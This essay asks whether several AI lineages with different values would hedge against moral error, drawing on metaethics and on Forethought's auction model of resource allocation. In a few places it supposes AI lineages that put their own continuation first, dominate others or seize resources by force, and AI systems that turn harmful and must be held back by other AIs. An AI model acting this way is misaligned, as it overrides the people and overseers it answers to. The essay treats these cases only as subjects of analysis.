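# How metaethics decides whether diverse AI values hedge against moral error

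## What is the diversity hedge, and what does it assume?

The diversity hedge is a proposal for a future in which artificial intelligence makes many of the decisions. Nobody knows for certain which values are right, so its supporters argue that it would be safer to let several AI lineages with different values hold resources than to settle on one. An AI lineage is a series of AI systems, each built from or by the previous one, that passes on a recognisable set of values.

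AI companies already face a small version of the choice between one set of values and many. Each company writes a constitution or model spec that sets out the values it wants its systems to have, then trains the systems to match. *A Thousand AI Constitutions*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, proposes that each leading company should instead build many kinds of AI on many constitutions. If a company relies on a single document and its values are wrong, every later system it builds may inherit the mistake.

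Whether a mixture of lineages protects against such a mistake depends on what a moral mistake is. That question belongs to metaethics, the study of what moral claims mean, what would make them true and how anyone could know them. Philosophers disagree about what it means for values to be wrong at least as much as they disagree about the values themselves.

### The argument

1. We are unsure which values are right.
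2. A single AI lineage would fix a single answer.
3. Several lineages with different values would cover more of the possible answers.
4. So a future shared among several lineages is safer than one that belongs to a single lineage.

The diversity hedge is attractive for the same reason as any spread of bets, because nobody has to know in advance which values are right. But its last step depends on two assumptions. If the right values end up with a tenth of the resources, that is a great improvement on nothing only if a tenth of the resources produces a decent share of the value and the other lineages leave that tenth alone.

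AI researchers are more likely to dispute the second step, since one system can hold several moral views. *Accounting for Context* (2026) discusses AI systems with moral credences, or degrees of belief in rival ethical theories. *Positive Alignment* (2026) calls for systems that can represent several conceptions of the good and reason about the trade-offs among them, because these systems serve such different societies. Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, favour a "parliamentary approach", named after the moral parliament, a device in ethics in which imaginary delegates for rival theories debate and bargain over a decision. If any of these designs worked well, one lineage could contain the diversity, and there would be much less reason for the hedge.

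I don't think they dispose of step 2, however.

A system that assigns credences to moral theories still fixes which theories it considers, how much weight each gets and how to combine them. *Accounting for Context* gives an example in which half of a population judges acts by duties and half by consequences, and each theory gets a credence of 0.5. That number is the share of people who hold each view. It may not be the probability that the view is right, and a lineage that got this wrong would carry the error into everything it did. Step 2 therefore holds in a weaker form, in which one lineage fixes one way of handling moral doubt.

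### Who argues for diverse AI, and on what grounds

Plenty of people now want many different AIs. Few of them want this because they are unsure which values are right.

In April 2026, King's College London's *Researchers argue for diversity over control in AI development* (2026) announced a paper in PNAS Nexus, *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (2026). The paper offers a proof that nobody can guarantee perfect alignment, in which a sufficiently general AI always acts in line with human values and interests. The proof rests on results from mathematical logic about questions that no procedure can settle. The paper's proposed remedy, called agentic neurodivergence, is a population of competing AIs whose goals overlap only partly or not at all, so that when one turns harmful the others can hold it back.

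An earlier version of the paper, *Neurodivergent Influenceability as a Contingent Solution to the AI Alignment Problem* (Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues, 2025), argues that the chance of all the agents turning harmful at once falls exponentially as their number grows, provided that they are independent and have unrelated objectives. If ten independent agents each had an even chance of going wrong, all ten would do so in about one case in a thousand, but at least one would do so in about 999. Diversity therefore protects against harm only if the sound agents can restrain the others. It is also doubtful that the agents would be independent. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues found that the commercial models they tested had similar ethical profiles, and suggested shared biases in the training data as a possible cause.

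Even apart from those doubts, the King's proposal is a different kind of insurance. It takes human interests as the standard and protects against an AI that departs from them, so someone who is certain about morality could still want it.

In *AI Safety Requires Pluralism, Not a Single Moral Operating System*, an essay for the website Tech Policy Press, Lehrer (2025) argues for pluralism on several grounds. The philosophical one is Isaiah Berlin's value pluralism, the view that there are many genuine goods, such as freedom and equality, and that they often conflict irreconcilably. Lehrer explicitly distinguishes this from moral uncertainty. The deepest truth of moral life, on this view, is "not that we lack knowledge of the good". A pluralist of this kind claims to know that value is plural.

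Other parts of the essay make engineering and political arguments. If all AIs share the same assumptions, one design flaw could spread through billions of systems, whereas differences between them would limit the spread. Lehrer also fears concentrated power, even in the hands of a superintelligence that is right about everything, a case where a hedge against error offers nothing. Lehrer comes closest to an argument from moral uncertainty in claiming that AIs will acquire practical judgement by disagreeing with users and with one another. This assumes that today's moral judgement can improve. It gives a reason for variety while the systems learn, but leaves open whether AIs with different values should keep holding resources afterwards.

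The technologist Ramez Naam's argument is less like the hedge. In *Two AI Futures to Choose From* (2026), he contrasts a "Singleton" future, with one extremely powerful AI, with a "Plural" one, and prefers the second for its resilience and its checks and balances. In *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer* (2026), he names concentration of power as the greatest risk. Singer and Garzino Demo (2026), in *The Future of AI is Many, Not One*, do address uncertainty, but it is scientific rather than moral. They want groups of AI agents that think differently because they expect such groups to make deeper discoveries.

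*A Thousand AI Constitutions* gives four reasons for diverse AI values: lower risk, greater political legitimacy, value that emerges from the mixture, and avoiding lock-in, in which one set of values becomes too entrenched to change. Avoiding lock-in is the closest to moral uncertainty, since the usual reason to keep values open to revision is that the present ones may be mistaken. Legitimacy doesn't depend on moral uncertainty, because a government can owe its citizens a say even when it knows the right answer.

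The closest argument to the hedge is about people. *The value of moral diversity*, from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, asks how many people should hold power after an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI progress speeds up enormously. One reason it gives for a larger number is that each extra powerholder is another chance that somebody will pursue the correct values. Replacing "powerholder" with "lineage" gives steps 1 to 4, but the argument doesn't automatically carry over, because the piece's estimates rest on how much living humans differ from one another.

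### Four assumptions

The hedge needs a standard by which a lineage's values could be mistaken, and that standard cannot be whatever the winning lineage values. If a lineage took control of everything and its own satisfaction with its history settled whether it was right, every possible winner would be right, and no earlier choice of policy could have made a good outcome more likely. The standard can still depend on a particular person's values. Forethought's author uses "correct" to mean the values that the author would endorse on reflection, and those stay the same whoever wins.

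The hedge also requires uncertainty about what the standard favours that would remain even if the empirical facts were known. Disagreement alone does not show such uncertainty. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* points out that many apparently moral disputes depend on empirical facts, as when two people disagree about legal euthanasia only because they expect different effects on society. Better evidence would settle that dispute, and a single lineage could gather it. Berlin's conflicts do not show such uncertainty either, because a person can be sure that freedom and equality both matter and still face a painful choice between them.

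Next, the lineages have to differ where we are uncertain. Counting lineages is a poor way to check this, as Mitic, Sedahmed and colleagues (2026) found in *The Constitutional Coverage Trilemma in AI Governance*. They measured how 23 leading AI models rank safety, helpfulness, honesty, autonomy and equity, and gave similar trade-offs to 1,649 people in the United States. The participants' priorities were spread over all five values, with no group as large as a third. A menu of only two models, one devoted to honesty and one to autonomy, would have had 47% lower average regret than a menu of all 23 existing models. Regret here is the gap between how well the available models suit a person and how well their ideal model would. Mitic and colleagues studied whether AI serves its users, and popular values may not be the right ones. Their result still counts against step 3 as it stands, because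 23 systems can cover a narrower range of values than two well-chosen ones.

Values can also differ more than they appear to. People with very different outlooks agree that health, wealth and autonomy are good, but *Convergence and Compromise* notes that these things are useful for almost any goal. Two lineages might therefore cooperate on medicine and energy for a century, then want to use the galaxy in quite different ways.

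The remaining assumption is that at least one lineage would meet the standard, or come near it. If every lineage learns its values from human writing, and human writing has missed something very important, then a hundred lineages would do no better than one. *The value of moral diversity* considers a case of this sort, in which most value systems focus mainly on consciousness but a totally different kind of moral good exists. A planner could try to avoid this problem by admitting stranger and stranger values, but then a larger part of the future would probably go to values that are simply bad. The third and fourth assumptions are therefore each easy to satisfy alone, but harder to satisfy together without too great a loss.

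### What would make a moral judgement true?

All four assumptions use the word "right" or a similar word, which means something different under each metaethical position. The judgement that *it would be bad to fill a galaxy with copies of a single happy mind* can illustrate the differences. Thoughtful people are unsure about it, and AI lineages with plenty of resources might have to act on it.

Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks or wants. On this view, the judgement about the copies can be true even if every mind, including the copies, is happy with the arrangement. Realists disagree about what moral facts consist in. Naturalist realists hold that they consist in ordinary facts about the world, such as facts about what makes lives go well.

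Anti-realists deny all this. According to subjectivism, one form of anti-realism, what is good, as a given person uses the word, depends on that person's attitudes. If Ana recoils from the copies and Ben does not, both may be speaking truly when Ana calls the copies bad and Ben says they aren't. Many subjectivists base what is good on a person's idealised values rather than momentary reactions. These are the values the person would hold after informed reflection of a kind they endorse. On this view people can still be wrong about what is good. If Ana would stop minding the copies after learning what their lives were like, Ana's first verdict was wrong by Ana's own standards.

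Expressivists think Ana's judgement expresses disapproval of the copies, much as a groan would, though with far more structure. They don't think it describes anything, even her own attitudes. Many expressivists will still call the judgement "true" as a way of agreeing with it. Error theorists think Ana is trying to state a moral fact, but that there are no moral facts. They therefore think her judgement is untrue, and so is the claim that it would be good to make the copies.

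A separate dispute is whether moral judgements necessarily motivate. Suppose an AI lineage sincerely comes to believe that the copies would be bad. Motivational internalists hold that it must then have some motivation, perhaps a weak one, not to make them. Externalists think it could fully understand and believe the judgement and still go on copying, with no motivation to stop.

*Making Metaethics Work for AI* (Klincewicz and Frank, 2018) is an early study of what these positions mean for machines. It considers an AI that advises people on moral decisions, for example in a hospital or a criminal court. An adviser designed on realist assumptions would be like a "moral microscope", revealing moral facts that people cannot see unaided. But there is no agreed method for checking what it reveals, whereas scientists can test a claim about a molecule by experiment. If its advice conflicted with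 ordinary moral norms, users could not tell which to trust. An anti-realist adviser would be more like an automated food critic, with sophisticated opinions that the user is free to ignore. The paper concludes that anti-realism brings fewer serious risks for now, but also removes the reason to build the adviser.

Their comparison concerns what designers assume about value, but the diversity hedge depends on what is actually true about it. If realism is true, an AI modeled on the food critic can still recommend the wrong patient for a liver transplant, even though it claims no authority.

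### Wei Dai's six alternatives

What different minds would value after careful thought matters more for the hedge than the meaning of moral language, which is what textbook positions mostly concern. Wei Dai's *Six Plausible Meta-Ethical Alternatives*, a post on the forum LessWrong, sorts the possibilities in roughly this way. Its six alternatives range from facts that bind every mind to no normative facts at all, meaning no facts about what one should value, do or believe.

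| | What there are facts about | The judgement about the copies | Dai's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | What every mind should value; most advanced civilisations discover these facts and come to share similar preferences | One answer for all, and most minds act on it | Realist and internalist |
| 2 | What every mind should value; most minds feel the pull of these facts, but other motives share control | One answer for all, and most minds give it some weight | Realist and externalist |
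| 3 | How a mind should turn its emotions, drives and intuitions into preferences | Answers may differ between minds, and a mind can reach the wrong one for itself | Relativist |
| 4 | No facts of the kinds above, but each person's reflection settles in one place | Each person's settled verdict is that person's answer | Subjectivist |
| 5 | Only what is rational; reflection can end in different places | The same person might settle on either verdict | Moral anti-realist |
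| 6 | Nothing normative, including what is rational | No correct answer, and no uniquely rational way to act on one | Normative anti-realist |

Alternatives 3 and 4 are easy to confuse because both allow Ana and Ben to end up with different values after careful thought. Under alternative 3, there are right and wrong ways to do the thinking, so Ana could reach a stable view and still be wrong. Under alternative 4, the only standard is whether her view is stable. Under alternative 5, even that stability is missing. In Dai's example, the outcome might depend on whether a person drank a cup of coffee before starting to reflect.

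Dai's labels do not match the standard ones exactly. Alternatives 3 to 5 are all anti-realist if realism requires moral truths that hold regardless of what anyone wants, but Dai uses the term "moral anti-realist" only for the fifth. One reader replied that alternative 2 is a weaker form of internalism, which seems fair, since the minds it describes find moral facts motivating. Expressivism and error theory do not have their own rows because Dai mostly sets aside disputes about what moral words mean. Dai also leaves out cooperation, so an agreement among most minds to pool their preferences would not make alternative 1 true.

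The scale has gaps that matter when the minds in question include AI lineages. Its two realist rows both assume that most intelligent beings respond to moral facts at least in part, so it has no row for facts that most minds never discover, or discover and ignore. Another reader suggested a mixed case, in which no values bind all intelligent beings but most humans, once consistent, would share similar ones. Dai regarded this as a subdivision of alternatives 4 and 5, but it matters a great deal for deciding which lineages to build, because humans could agree among themselves about the copies while an AI lineage that reasoned just as carefully reached the opposite verdict.

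## How can spreading resources over many value systems raise expected value?

Suppose a planner must allocate resources between two AI lineages. Exactly one has the right values, and each is equally likely to be that one. The planner can give everything to one lineage or half to each. One way to compare these options is by expected value, the average value of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities.

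If value is linear, it grows in proportion to the resources devoted to it, so the future is worth 1 if the right lineage holds everything and 0.5 if it holds half. Backing one of two lineages gives 1 or 0 with equal probability, for an expected value of 0.5. Splitting resources evenly between them guarantees 0.5. The split therefore cuts the variance, a measure of how widely outcomes spread around their average, from 0.25 to zero without changing the expected value.

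A planner who dislikes risk might still prefer the split, just as many people would take a sure half-million over a coin toss for a million. But someone who cares only about expected value has no reason to prefer either option.

Splitting also lowers expected value as soon as one lineage looks more likely to be right. If the planner is 90% sure of the first lineage, backing it gives an expected value of 0.9, while an equal split still gives 0.5. When value is linear in resources, the expected value of each unit is proportional to the probability that its holder is right, so every unit should go to the lineage most likely to be right. Doubt about which values are right is therefore not enough to justify the hedge.

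### Diminishing returns

Diminishing returns would favor spreading resources. Suppose value is the square root of the right lineage's share. Backing one of two equally likely lineages still gives an expected value of 0.5, but splitting equally now gives √0.5, or about 0.71. The right lineage produces 71% of the possible value with the first half of the resources and only 29% with the second half, so splitting gains more if the single pick would have been wrong than it loses if the pick would have been right. With a hundred equally likely lineages, one of them right, an equal split gives 0.1 and a random pick gives 0.01.

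Diminishing returns don't justify equal shares in general. For the planner who is 90% sure of the first lineage, the best division under the square-root rule is proportional to the squares of the two probabilities, or 81 to 1. The second lineage gets about 1.2% of the resources, and expected value rises from 0.9 to 0.906. An equal split would lower it to 0.71. Diminishing returns can therefore justify giving an unlikely lineage some resources, but both its share and the gain in expected value may be small.

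Returns could also be increasing. If value were the square of the share, perhaps because a good civilisation needs to be free of competitors, the split would have an expected value of 0.25, compared with 0.5 for backing one lineage.

Whether value has diminishing returns is a question for ethics. Total utilitarianism ranks outcomes by their total wellbeing, so value increases linearly with the number of equally happy minds. In Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill objects that, with fixed resources, a total utilitarian can do no better than to find the few kinds of mind that produce the most wellbeing per unit of resources and copy them over and over. He proposes that each additional near-duplicate should add less value.

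To make this precise, he imagines a landscape of possible experiences, with similar experiences close together. Each good experience adds intensity to its own spot and to the spots around it. A spot's value rises with its intensity, but ever more slowly towards a ceiling. The value of a world is the sum of the values of all the spots, minus a similar sum for bad experiences.

On this view, variety could greatly increase total value. Suppose that *x* units of resources spent on one kind of experience produce x/(1+x) units of value, ignoring any effect on neighbouring kinds. A lineage that spends ten units on a single kind produces 10/11, or about 0.91. Ten lineages that each spend one unit on a very different kind produce 1/2 each, or 5 in total.

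This gain has nothing to do with moral uncertainty. All ten lineages produce real value, and one lineage that accepted MacAskill's view would do at least as well by spreading its own ten units over the ten kinds. MacAskill considers whether people like variety only as a hedge, because they don't know what has value. He agrees that hedging sometimes makes sense, but argues that variety is also good in itself.

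His preferred version of the view also stays close to linear until a great many very similar experiences exist, and each experience affects only a tiny part of the landscape. A lineage that kept finding new kinds of good experience could therefore continue for a very long time before its returns fell much. Anyone defending the hedge has to address the case where value is linear or close to it.

### Rare actors with the right values

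Even if value is linear in resources, spreading resources can raise expected value if most actors don't want most of the resources. *The value of moral diversity* (Forethought, April 2026) models this and credits the idea to MacAskill. It assumes that the correct values are linear, although its author thinks they may well have diminishing returns, which would probably strengthen the case for diversity.

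The model has three kinds of powerholder. Bodhisattvas, named after the compassionate figures of Buddhism, pursue the correct values, which Forethought supposes would mean filling as much of the universe as possible with diverse flourishing beings. Rivals want the same resources for other ends, such as keeping space untouched or filling it with copies of themselves. Easygoers are easy to satisfy, because they want the Milky Way to be a pleasant utopia and don't much care what happens beyond it.

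After an intelligence explosion, the powerholders bid for space in an auction. The easygoers push up prices in the Milky Way and nearby galaxies, but the distant galaxies stay cheap, and the bodhisattvas and rivals divide those between them. Since nearly all the resources are far away, the model measures the value of the future by the bodhisattvas' share of them:

value = B / (B + R)

Here B is the number of bodhisattvas and R the number of rivals, and both kinds have equal wealth on average. The number of easygoers doesn't appear in the formula. Among a thousand powerholders, a single bodhisattva with no rivals achieves a value of 1. With one rival, the value is 1/2, and with three it is 1/4. If the thousand powerholders had each received an equal part of the universe and kept it, the bodhisattva would have achieved 1/1,000.

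Because the easygoers are indifferent, they and the bodhisattvas have resource-compatible values, meaning that the same stock of resources can largely satisfy both. A bodhisattva can therefore get far more than an equal share without anyone else losing much they care about.

To find the expected value, suppose that each of N powerholders is independently a bodhisattva with probability p, a rival with probability q, and otherwise an easygoer. The chance that there are no bodhisattvas or rivals at all is (1−p−q)^N, and in that case the value is zero. Otherwise at least one powerholder wants the distant galaxies. Each powerholder who wants them is a bodhisattva with probability p/(p+q), so the bodhisattvas' expected share is p/(p+q), however many bidders there are. Multiplying this share by the chance of having any bidders gives:

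expected value = p/(p+q) × (1 − (1−p−q)^N)

Forethought's example sets both rates at 1 in 10,000, which gives these results:

| Powerholders (N) | Chance of at least one bodhisattva or rival | Expected value with the auction | Expected value if everyone keeps an equal part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0002 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| 12 | 0.0024 | 0.0012 | 0.0001 |
| 1,000 | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.0001 |
| 10,000 | 0.86 | 0.43 | 0.0001 |
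| 100,000 | almost 1 | 0.50 | 0.0001 |

The last column shows that without trade, expected value is the same for any number of powerholders. More powerholders mean more chances of finding a bodhisattva, but each bodhisattva holds a proportionally smaller part of the universe. With the auction, increasing the number of powerholders from one to 100,000 multiplies expected value by five thousand.

When there are few powerholders, expected value is close to N × p, and the rate of rivals hardly matters because two bidders are unlikely to appear at once. As the number of powerholders grows, rivals limit how high expected value can go. Once there are almost certainly some bidders, adding powerholders reduces only the variance. For example, going from 100,000 powerholders to a million leaves the average at 0.5 but shrinks the standard deviation, the typical distance of the outcome from its average,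 from about 0.11 to 0.04.

A rare correct view might also add value by spreading to others. In *The Intrinsic Value of Diversity* (2026), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel describes a draft paper in which Olivia Bailey and Thi Nguyen argue that society benefits when some people develop unusual moral visions. Most will be mistaken, but people may eventually recognise a few as moral advances, as they did with early opposition to slavery.

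Bodhisattvas in Forethought's auction can buy galaxies without convincing anyone, but persuasion could achieve more. If one correct actor could win over everyone else, expected value would equal the chance that at least one actor is correct. For 10,000 actors, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of being correct, that is 0.63, compared with 0.43 under the auction.

Persuasion works only if others can recognise the right view when they meet it. It may also need fewer powerholders if some are what Forethought calls "superreflectors", people who would have superintelligent AI build the strongest case for every known human value system and invent millions of new ones. A single superreflector could find most of the insights that many advocates of rare values would have contributed. Forethought guesses that between 1 in 10 and 1 in 10,000 people would be superreflectors.

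### How rare are the right values?

Forethought estimates p by multiplying three guesses about living humans. Between 0.1% and 50% would be committed strongly enough to doing the most good with most of their resources. Of these, 10% to 50% would reflect on their values in the right way. Of those, 1% to 100% would have started from the right moral intuitions. The product ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 4.

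The case for a dozen lineages depends on where in that range the rate falls. If rivals are as common as bodhisattvas and each has a rate of 1 in 4, twelve actors bring expected value to almost exactly 0.5, so a thirteenth would add very little. If each has a rate of 1 in a million, twelve actors bring it to only about 0.00001.

When the rate is so uncertain, expected value rises more gradually with the number of actors than it does in the table. If bodhisattvas and rivals are equally likely to each make up 1 in 10 actors, 1 in 100, and so on down to 1 in a million, expected value averages about 0.09 with ten actors, 0.17 with a hundred, 0.26 with a thousand and 0.34 with ten thousand. Each tenfold increase adds roughly the same amount. Forethought finds a similar pattern, with gains continuing until somewhere between 100,000 and a million powerholders, although the best number falls to about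 10,000 if a few actors would destroy everything and could do so alone.

The same averaging gives about 0.10 for a dozen actors, much higher than the 0.0012 in the table. But nearly 98% of it comes from the two cases in which bodhisattvas make up at least 1 in 100 actors. With a small number of lineages, then, the hedge depends mostly on the right values being fairly common. People who defend it on the grounds that the right values might be extremely rare need either thousands of lineages or a way to choose lineages much better than chance.

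### What if most actors want the distant galaxies?

The gain from the auction depends on having plenty of easygoers. If bodhisattvas are still 1 in 10,000 but rivals make up 1 in 100, expected value levels off at about 0.01 after a few hundred actors. If half of all actors are rivals, it never rises above 0.0002, only twice the expected value with a single randomly chosen actor.

In the extreme case, every actor is either right or a rival, so p + q = 1. The formula then reduces to p, and N makes no difference because nobody has unwanted resources to sell to the actors with the right values. If p is 1/2, the result is 0.5 whether there is one actor or a million, the same as for the planner with two lineages and linear value.

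Easygoers might not stay easygoing once superintelligence has met their more modest wants. In Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* (August 2025), MacAskill warned that many groups might then come to value resources linearly. Someone with a perfect life and a perfect home planet may still have a faint preference about distant galaxies, which could be the only preference they have left to act on. *The value of moral diversity* raises the same doubt and adds that new technology might let people benefit personally from enormous amounts of resources.

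Such a change could badly weaken the hedge without making anybody's values worse in an ordinary sense. An easygoer that developed a mild preference for having copies of itself in every galaxy would bid for space it previously left to others, and a bodhisattva would have to outbid it or bargain with it. Forethought models such bargains separately, with actors jointly funding goods that they all value a little.

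### Errors that lineages share

The formula also treats actors as independent draws, so one actor's mistake doesn't change the probability that the others are mistaken. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues found similar ethical profiles in commercial models, so AI lineages could easily fail this condition.

Suppose that 12,000 lineages come from twelve training programmes, a thousand from each, and that each programme produces only bodhisattvas, only rivals or only easygoers. Lineages from the same programme may still differ in tone, in the causes they favour and in how they weigh honesty against kindness, but there are only twelve independent draws. With both rates at 1 in 10,000, expected value is 0.0012, compared with 0.45 for 12,000 independent lineages. If all 12,000 came from a single programme, it would be 0.0001, the same as for one lineage.

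Some errors could extend to every programme at once. Let *s* be the probability that all lineages share a flaw that puts the right values out of reach, such as a gap in the human writing they all learned from. Let *m* be the number of independent groups, each with the same number of lineages, and let p and q now be the rates that apply when there is no such flaw. The formula becomes:

expected value = (1 − s) × p/(p+q) × (1 − (1−p−q)^m)

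If the chance of a universal flaw is 80% and the two rates are equal, expected value cannot exceed 0.1, however many groups there are. A planner would then do better to look for a new source of values than to train another thousand lineages on the existing values.

Uncertainty about p has a similar but weaker effect. If nobody knows whether the right values are common or rare, evidence that one lineage has gone wrong is also some evidence that the others have, even if no lineage influenced another.

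Forethought acknowledges this problem for people, expecting powerholders to be more alike than randomly chosen humans in most scenarios where power is concentrated. The problem is most serious for small groups, such as the employees of one AI company who seize power together. Small groups are also where an extra independent actor would add the most.

### From human powerholders to AI lineages

Forethought built its model for human powerholders, so the human estimates of p and q don't apply when the model is extended to AI lineages. AI developers choose much of what their systems value, so a lineage is not a random draw from any population. Careful design might make the right values far more common among AI lineages than among people, but they might be rarer if every company trained its systems to have values that the public already finds comfortable.

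Developers also have some control over q. A company could try to build lineages with modest wants, so that most would be easygoers and leave distant resources to whichever lineage had a use for them. But later generations of a lineage might want more, so the hedge would work only if the easygoing values lasted as long as the resources remained open to bidding.

The ratio B/(B+R) holds only if bodhisattvas and rivals can bid about equally. If a lineage with the right values has 1% of the wealth and its only rival has 99%, it should expect about 1% of the distant galaxies. A lineage that cares about growth above all might well be richer by the time of the auction.

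There also has to be an auction, or some other peaceful way for resources to pass from those who hardly want them to those who value them. Lineages that take resources by force would not leave the distant galaxies to the highest bidder. MacAskill notes in Forethought's piece on morally motivated actors that, even without open conflict, some groups could commit to producing things that others regard as bad unless the others hand over resources.

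A metaethical position changes only the numbers that go into the auction and the arithmetic. Forethought's guess that between 1% and 100% of committed, careful people start from the right intuitions is partly a guess about metaethics, since the figure would be 100% if good reflection led everyone to the same answer from any starting point. Which position is true helps determine how many lineages would pursue the right values, how many would want the same resources for something else, and how likely they are to all be wrong together.

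## Is diversity needed if moral truth draws all minds together?

If careful reflection led every mind to the same correct values, it would hardly matter which AI lineage held the resources. A lineage that started out wanting to fill a galaxy with copies of a single happy mind might discover on reflection that this would be bad and stop wanting it. Dai's first alternative describes such a world, and several philosophers have given reasons to expect this kind of convergence.

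Agreement on the correct moral view would not be enough, because people must also want to act on it. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse ask whether most people with power would do both. The motivation they have in mind is to do good "de dicto", philosophers' term for wanting to do whatever is in fact best. Suppose Alice gives money to the poor. If she has this motivation, she will switch to another cause when she learns that it matters more, but if she cares only about the poor, she will keep giving to them.

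### Would fully rational minds want the same things?

Michael Smith gave a well-known argument for convergence in *The Moral Problem* (1994), where he held that something is desirable only if every fully rational being would want it. *Do the desires of rational agents converge?* (Sobel 1999) sets out what full rationality involves in this argument. A fully rational person has no false beliefs and all the relevant true ones, imagines the options properly, makes no mistakes about how to reach a goal, isn't depressed or apathetic, and tries to make their desires fit together. These conditions don't mention any particular goal, so it would be striking if everyone who met them ended up with the same goals.

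On Smith's account, a moral argument could change the desires of an AI that began by wanting a galaxy of copies, because a rational mind's desires have to fit its beliefs about what is desirable. If a good argument convinced the AI that the copies were undesirable, it would be incoherent to go on wanting them. Smith thought that moral arguments tend to lead people to agree, as they did over slavery, and that the best explanation is that people are gradually discovering moral truths.

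Sobel objects that Smith needs agreement among all possible agents, however different their original desires. Requiring agreement only among actual humans would be "as if we could make ourselves right by killing dissenters". Most of the arguments that produced agreement in the past were between people who already shared much of their moral vocabulary and education, and many relied on religious authority. They therefore offer little evidence about whether a mind without that background would come to agree.

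Smith himself now thinks the argument failed. In *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, Smith (2024) imagines two excellent philosophers called Shinger and Shcanlon, whose names echo the utilitarian Peter Singer and the contractualist T. M. Scanlon. Each studies the other's premises, finds reasons to reject them and reaches a coherent set of beliefs and desires, yet they still want different things. To tell which of them is the ideal reasoner, we would need to know whose premises were credible, and for that we would need to know what is desirable. But the agreement of ideal reasoners was supposed to establish what is desirable.

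Smith's replacement argument starts from the definition of an agent as a being that has desires and acts on beliefs about how to satisfy them. Just as some parasites are better than others at living off a host, some agents are better than others at being agents, and the best ones reliably do what they have reason to do. They can't be reliable if other agents, or their own later selves, interfere. Smith concludes that an ideal agent would want everyone to have the abilities that agency requires, and want not to interfere with anyone's use of them. He applies this standard to every possible reflective agent, which would include an AI with a wholly alien starting point.

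A lineage strong enough to dominate everyone might answer that it doesn't need their cooperation. Smith's ideal agents live among other ideal agents, so the ideal excludes domination. But the lineage could accept that it fell short of the ideal and dominate anyway.

Even a lineage that fully accepted the ideal would have a lot of freedom, because Smith leaves the content and weight of the two desires vague and thinks agents may otherwise want whatever they like. Two lineages could help everyone, interfere with no one and still want the same empty galaxies, one for many kinds of flourishing and the other for copies of itself. Smith's narrower convergence might keep the auction peaceful, but it would not make the rivals selfless.

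### Do the best moral theories meet?

Derek Parfit looked for convergence between moral theories. In *On What Matters* (2011), he took three traditions that philosophers usually treat as opponents and tried to find the best version of each. Baumann (2021), in *In Search of the Trinity*, explains the argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. The best Kantian theory recommends the principles that everyone could rationally will to be universal laws.
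2. The best form of rule consequentialism recommends the principles whose universal acceptance would make things go best.
3. Everyone has strong enough impartial reasons to choose the principles that make things go best, so these are the principles that everyone could rationally will.
4. Very probably, they are also the principles that nobody could reasonably reject, which are the ones that the best contractualist theory recommends.

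Parfit concluded that Kantians, consequentialists and contractualists are "climbing the same mountain on different sides".

For Parfit, reasons do not depend on desires. An AI that wanted only copies of itself would have as much reason to prevent agony as anyone else, and if it responded to its reasons, it would be drawn to the same principles. This conclusion depends on step 3, which is controversial because it requires that reasons to favour oneself or one's own projects never outweigh impartial ones. Crisp (2020), in *Are We Climbing the Same Mountain?*, follows the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick in seeing the main debate in ethics as between consequentialists, deontologists and egoists. Parfit does not include egoists among those climbing the mountain, and an AI lineage that put its own continuation first would look more like an egoist than a Kantian.

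Baumann grants that the argument works, but objects that the three theories would still disagree about why acts are wrong, and that their verdicts, being the same, couldn't settle which theory is right. That may trouble a realist, but it would matter little to whether diversity hedges against moral error, because lineages that agreed about every act would do the same things with a galaxy.

Step 2 has a more important gap. Which principles make things go best depends on which outcomes are best, so two lineages could accept all of Parfit's conclusions and still disagree about whether a galaxy of copies is better than a galaxy of varied lives.

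### Can experience show what is good?

MacAskill and Moorhouse also consider a view they call "meta-ethical hedonism". On this view, goodness is a property of conscious experiences, and a mind that has a good experience is in direct contact with its goodness, which makes the mind more likely to believe it is good. An AI with alien values could therefore come to believe that pleasure is good by feeling it, without having to follow a moral argument.

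An AI without consciousness could not do this. *Can AI do philosophy?*, a guest post for Forethought by the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog, offers two replies. Such an AI would probably pick up human judgements from its training data, and current models already class pointless, intense pain as bad. Failing that, people could build conscious AIs to do the moral thinking. But an AI that only mirrors human judgements has no access of its own to the good and would share their mistakes. Building conscious AIs seems more promising, if somebody can tell which AIs are conscious.

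Even conscious minds might miss much of what is good. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that the best experiences may be so alien that existing minds could not have them without becoming something else, just as a bat could not know what it is like to be human and remain a bat. A mind could also learn that its own pleasure is good without wanting to create pleasure for others.

Knowing how an experience feels also isn't enough to know how much value a second copy of it adds. A total utilitarian and a supporter of MacAskill's saturation view could agree completely about what one happy life is like but disagree about whether to fill a galaxy with copies of it.

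### How much would diversity add?

If convergence were wide, accurate and motivating, nearly every lineage would be a bodhisattva and p would be close to 1, because the auction model classifies a lineage by its values after reflection. If 95% of lineages were bodhisattvas, 3% rivals and 2% easygoers, a single lineage would give an expected value of 0.95, and an unlimited number would raise it only to 0.97. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that, if minds do converge in this way, a single dictator of the whole world might well work out what makes the future valuable and then achieve most of it. A surprising number of their early readers held this view.

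Diversity could still protect against lineages that never finish reflecting. A lineage might lose interest or make irreversible decisions too early. It might also adopt a false idea that spreads easily and makes its holders less likely to change their minds. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this kind of idea to a black hole.

If each lineage independently has a 20% chance of getting stuck in one of these ways, a single lineage gives an expected value of 0.8. Three lineages raise it to 0.992 if stuck lineages become easygoers or the others can persuade them. But if stuck lineages become stubborn rivals, expected value stays at 0.8 however many lineages there are, because none has unwanted resources to sell.

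Contact between lineages can also do harm. If each of twelve lineages has a 5% chance of inventing a persuasive falsehood that then spreads to all the rest, the chance that such a falsehood reaches every lineage is 46%, compared with 5% for a single lineage. Some isolation is therefore needed to protect against persuasive falsehoods, but lineages must be in contact for one that is stuck to be persuaded to change its views.

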